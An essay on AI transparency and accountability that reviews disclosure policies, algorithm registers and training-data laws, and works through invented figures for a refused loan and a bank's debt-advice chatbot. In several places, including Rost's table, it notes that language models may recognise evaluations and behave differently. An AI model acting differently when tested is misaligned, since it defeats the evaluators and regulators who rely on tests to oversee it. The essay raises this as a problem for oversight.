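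They propose starting with error rates, which reveal little to competitors or to people who want to game the system. Suppose a bank's model wrongly refuses 15% of the women who would have repaid a loan but only 5% of such men. Under their proposal, the bank would have to justify the gap or disclose more. The same could apply if the model makes far more errors of one kind than another. If it wrongly refuses 3,000 people for every 100 it wrongly approves, the bank may have tuned it to avoid its own losses at the applicants' expense. The bank might have a good defence, since one default can wipe out the profit on many loans, but it would have to present it in public or to a regulator.

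These figures are harder for lenders to get than the proposal suggests, because a bank doesn't normally find out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

### Whether Kroll's questions remove opacity or manage it

Opacity is always relative to a question, and Kroll's approach answers some questions completely. A regulator can learn from the design records why the bank chose its model, and from the outcomes whether the model refuses more women than men. Amazon discovered by testing that its CV-screening system put women at a disadvantage, without having to explain each candidate's score.

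But the design records and outcomes don't necessarily show why the model gave one applicant 45 points. Kroll thinks this question matters less, because a right to individual explanations would tell people nothing about how a system treats whole groups and wouldn't give them much understanding of their own cases either. That may be a good reason for a regulator to focus on other questions, but it doesn't tell the applicant why she got her score. For her, Kroll's approach manages the opacity without removing it. In places he makes more modest claims himself, offering policy options "to manage opacity", accepting that learned models are generally hard to understand mechanically, and admitting that audits can't guarantee finding out how a system works.

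He also claims that inscrutability is always a choice. This is plainly true of a bank that could have used an equally accurate points table. It is true only in a much weaker sense of a hospital that uses a neural network to look for tumours because no readable model can find them. The hospital could refuse to use the network, but it would then lose the network's ability to find tumours.

Kroll's questions are still worth asking in such cases, because the answers help show whether the opacity can be removed. Suppose a bank's records show that its team tested a points table, found it half a percentage point less accurate than a neural network, and chose the network. The regulator then knows that the bank could have avoided the opacity, and how much accuracy it gained by using the network. If the team never tried a readable model, the bank has no grounds for saying that none would work, but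 it has a much better case if the team tried ten and all of them did badly.

Chatbots fit this approach less well. Their developers don't build them for one purpose, so there is no single set of requirements to check them against, and a bank or hospital that uses one has to say what the chatbot is for. Measuring outcomes is also less informative when a model can detect that it is being tested.

### Paying for disclosures that nobody can use

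Calls for transparency often assume that seeing inside a system lets people understand it, and that understanding it lets them control it. *Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) lists ten ways this can fail. Google's photo app labelled black people as gorillas, and engineers with full access to the system couldn't say exactly where the fault lay. An organisation can meet a demand for its records by printing hundreds of reams of paper and leaving others to search them. A system that keeps learning may have changed by the time anyone has read its code. If nobody has the power to act on what the documents reveal, publishing them may only make people more cynical.

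Of these four problems, only the engineers' might be fundamental. The organisation could provide a searchable file, the developer could publish updates, and a legislature could give a regulator the power to act. Ananny and Crawford therefore provide good evidence that disclosure alone often fails, but weaker evidence that no other remedy would remove the opacity.

Some governments publish registers of the algorithms they use. According to *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026), which looks at Germany, the most fundamental criticism of registers is that they may create a misleading impression of accountability. *Is This Not Enough?* (2026) discusses Canada's system for sorting visa applications, where standard forms of disclosure can look like accountability even though the people affected don't know how the system reached their results and try to make sense of them together. *Co-constructing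 sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) suggests that third parties acting for affected people could connect those people's experiences with the technical skill needed to investigate them. A visa applicant might find a register entry useless, but her lawyer might use it to work out which records to ask for.

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, identify three gaps in laws that make developers disclose their training data. The first is between a law's purpose and what it makes companies reveal. Suppose a novelist wants to know whether a developer trained a model on her book. California's AB 2013 makes developers say whether their data include copyrighted works. Large training datasets often do, so she can't learn from a "yes" whether her own book was used. She would need to ask about that title and get a yes or no, and Shen and colleagues found no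 current policy that gives her this right.

Another gap is between the law and its enforcement. AB 2013 doesn't put any particular agency in charge of enforcing it, and the law that would probably apply caps penalties at $2,500 per violation. A developer that fears a copyright lawsuit may prefer to risk the fine. Enforcement is also weak for food labels, which people often cite as a model for AI. In random samples from 1994, the FDA found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. Both the FDA and the Department of Agriculture later stopped checking labels this way.

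Even accurate disclosures may change nothing. American home buyers can face 50 different disclosure forms, which overwhelm them and don't stop predatory lending. Shen and colleagues recommend writing disclosures for journalists, academics and charities who can interpret them for everyone else. They also point out that consumers can't pressure developers if every good model relies on the same kind of data.

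The novelist's problem can be removed. A developer could search its training data for her book, so the fault lies with a law that requires developers to disclose the wrong fact. Giving her the model's weights would also be a mistake, because she couldn't read them, and even an expert often couldn't tell from them whether the book was in the data.

### When disclosure is not enough

Rost judged whether disclosure alone would end each of six kinds of opacity. The first four columns below follow his analysis, and the last lists what else might end the opacity.

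| Kind of opacity | Where it comes from | Rost's example | Is disclosure enough? | What else might end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | A company withholds information | COMPAS | Yes | Nothing else is needed |
| Complexity | There are too many systems for the reviewers | The FDA's AI devices | Partially | More reviewers |
| Regulatory | Standards bodies turn legal ideas such as fairness into technical rules | The EU's AI Act | Partially | Lawmakers settling the disputed points themselves |
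| Epistemic | Inspectors have no suitable way to measure what they are checking | Nuclear inspections as a model for AI | No | New methods of measurement, if anyone can find them |
| Adversarial | The system recognises tests and behaves differently | The UK's AI Security Institute | No | Possibly better tools for looking inside models |
| Self-referential | A developer sets the standards, runs the tests and judges the results | AI companies' voluntary commitments | No | An outside evaluator with legal powers |

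Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of uranium. AI evaluators can show that a model has an ability but can't prove that it lacks one, and publishing more documents wouldn't change this.

Rost's main distinction is whether the system or company under oversight can adapt to that oversight. A points table stays the same when a regulator reads it, but a language model may act differently when it detects a test. His verdicts don't quite fit this distinction, because he puts epistemic opacity on the side where disclosure should help, yet concludes that it doesn't. A nuclear-style inspection of AI would face the measurement problem even if no model ever tried to deceive anyone.

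The boundary also differs from the one between removable and fundamental opacity. Suppose a developer that evaluates itself publishes all its standards, test results and internal debates. Rost is right that this wouldn't be enough, because nobody outside the company could demand a better test or stop a release. But a legislature could appoint an outside evaluator and give it those powers. This opacity is removable because it comes from how people have organised the oversight, which they can change. Rost himself says that mandatory regulation could fix one weakness of voluntary commitments, which is that nobody outside has the power to correct a developer. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let in would be a start. An outside evaluator would still have to deal with models that recognise when they are being tested.

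Disclosure alone is enough to remove only one of the six kinds of opacity. Changes in staffing, law or institutions could probably remove three more. The other two might be fundamental, but the lack of a method for removing them today doesn't prove that.

Rost rated six cases for strain on six requirements for good governance, such as accountability. His ratings are one analyst's hypotheses. The most capable systems in his sample also have the weakest institutions overseeing them, so he can't tell which of the two causes the strain. One comparison suggests that institutions matter a good deal. Sentencing tools like COMPAS were under strain on three requirements, while the FDA, which oversees more complex systems, was under strain on only one.

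### The refused loan, step by step

Take again the woman whose bank refuses her a loan. She finds out why only if three things are true: the record of the decision is accessible, whoever reads it for her has the skill, and the model is intelligible enough for the record to contain an answer. Call the chances of these $a$, $s$ and $m$. If they are independent, the chance that she gets an answer is

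$$P = a \times s \times m.$$

To illustrate how the remedies interact, suppose that $a$ starts at 0.1, $s$ at 0.5 and $m$ at 0.2. These figures are invented.

| Remedies in place | $a$ | $s$ | $m$ | Chance of an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| Full disclosure | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| Disclosure and a readable model | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Disclosure, a readable model and a trained reader | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

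Full disclosure makes an answer ten times as likely, but 90% of applicants still don't get one. Other remedies would have achieved little without disclosure, because the product can't be larger than its smallest factor. While only 10% of records are accessible, at most 10% of applicants can get an answer, however readable the model is. Once all the records are open, the model becomes the smallest factor, and at most 20% of applicants can get an answer until the bank replaces it.

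The order of the remedies doesn't affect the final figure, but it strongly affects how useful each one seems. Suppose the bank refuses 20,000 people a year, and giving them trained advisers costs €1 million. If the advisers come first, the chance of an answer rises from 0.01 to 0.018, which is 160 more answers at €6,250 each. If they come after the other two remedies, it rises from 0.45 to 0.81, which is 7,200 more answers at about €139 each. A trial of advisers at a secretive bank would therefore make a good remedy look like a waste of money.

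If the bank will accept only two of the three remedies, disclosure and a readable model are the best pair, with a chance of 0.45. Disclosure and advisers give 0.18, and a readable model and advisers give 0.081.

A regulator could estimate the three factors with a version of the test of asking the builders:

1. Ask the bank's own analysts to explain 200 refusals. They have the records and the skill, so if they can explain 40, $m$ is about 0.2.
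2. Give ordinary applicants the full records of 200 refusals. If they can explain 20, their chance is 0.1, and dividing by $m$ gives an $s$ of 0.5.
3. Count how many of 200 refused applicants can explain their refusals now. If only two can, their chance is 0.01, and dividing by the 0.1 from the previous step gives an $a$ of 0.1.

The regulator must also check that the explanations are correct, because otherwise a bank with persuasive analysts would appear to have an intelligible model. The third estimate is also rough, because a few more or fewer lucky applicants would change it a lot.

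The factors may not be independent. A simple points table takes less skill to read, so a readable model may raise $s$ as well as $m$. If $s$ rose to 0.8, disclosure and the table would already give 0.72, and advisers would add much less. Secrecy can also hide how hard the records are to read. Suppose the bank has so far opened only its clearest records, and people with the skill can get an answer from 56% of these but only 16% of the rest. The average is still 20%. Someone judging by the open records would expect full disclosure to give ordinary applicants a chance of $0.5 \times 0.56 = 0.28$, but it would give them only 0.10.

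### A chatbot that nobody can fully explain

Now suppose the bank uses a large language model to advise customers who are in debt. A points table can't hold a conversation, so the bank can't make the system readable by replacing the model with one. It could use a fixed menu of questions and answers instead, and should test whether that would help customers as much. If it wouldn't, $m$ will stay low for some questions, but one system can have a different $m$ for each question:

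| Question about the chatbot | $m$ | Customer now ($a = 0.1$, $s = 0.5$) | Auditor with full access ($a = 1$, $s = 0.9$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did it tell this customer to stop paying her insurance? | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.045 |
| Does it give worse advice to people with foreign names? | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.72 |
| Did the bank instruct it to promote the bank's own loans? | 1 | 0.05 | 0.9 |

Full access and a skilled reader make the insurance question 18 times as likely to get an answer, but the chance is still under 5%. Research that doubled $m$ would raise the chance to only 9%. That research may be worth funding at a laboratory, where a discovery could help everyone who uses such models, but it is a poor way for one bank to protect its customers next year.

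The bank should spend most of its money on testing and on limiting what the chatbot may do. Tran recommends a similar shift for AI in general, towards certification and audits. He compares this to drug regulation, which includes clinical trials, staged approval, monitoring after release and compensation for harm.

Suppose the chatbot has a million conversations a year, and tests suggest that it gives seriously bad advice in 1,000 of them, 600 of which concern rent arrears. If a simple rule sends every conversation about arrears to a member of staff who gives correct advice, the bank prevents 600 serious mistakes a year without explaining any of them. If these conversations make up 5% of the total and take ten minutes each, staff will spend about 8,300 hours a year on them. The rule will miss some customers who describe their arrears in unusual words, and the tests may have missed rare mistakes,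 so the bank should also prevent the chatbot from moving money or changing anyone's account.

Giving auditors access is still worthwhile because they can answer the other two questions well. An auditor can repeat the same conversation 1,000 times, changing only the customer's name, and compare the advice. She can also read the bank's instructions to the chatbot, which are in ordinary language. If the bank instructed it to recommend the bank's own loans, this opacity was just secrecy, and the bank could not reasonably excuse it on the grounds that nobody understands language models.

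She can also check the tests the bank now relies on so heavily. Shen and colleagues point out that an evaluation isn't valid if the model saw the test questions in training. Suppose 300 of the bank's 1,000 test questions were in the training data, and the chatbot gets all of those right from memory but only 70% of the others. It will score 79% on the test but answer only 70% of customers' new questions correctly. The bank may not be able to discover this from the chatbot's answers, but an auditor who can search the developer's training data could find many of the repeated questions and remove them from the test.
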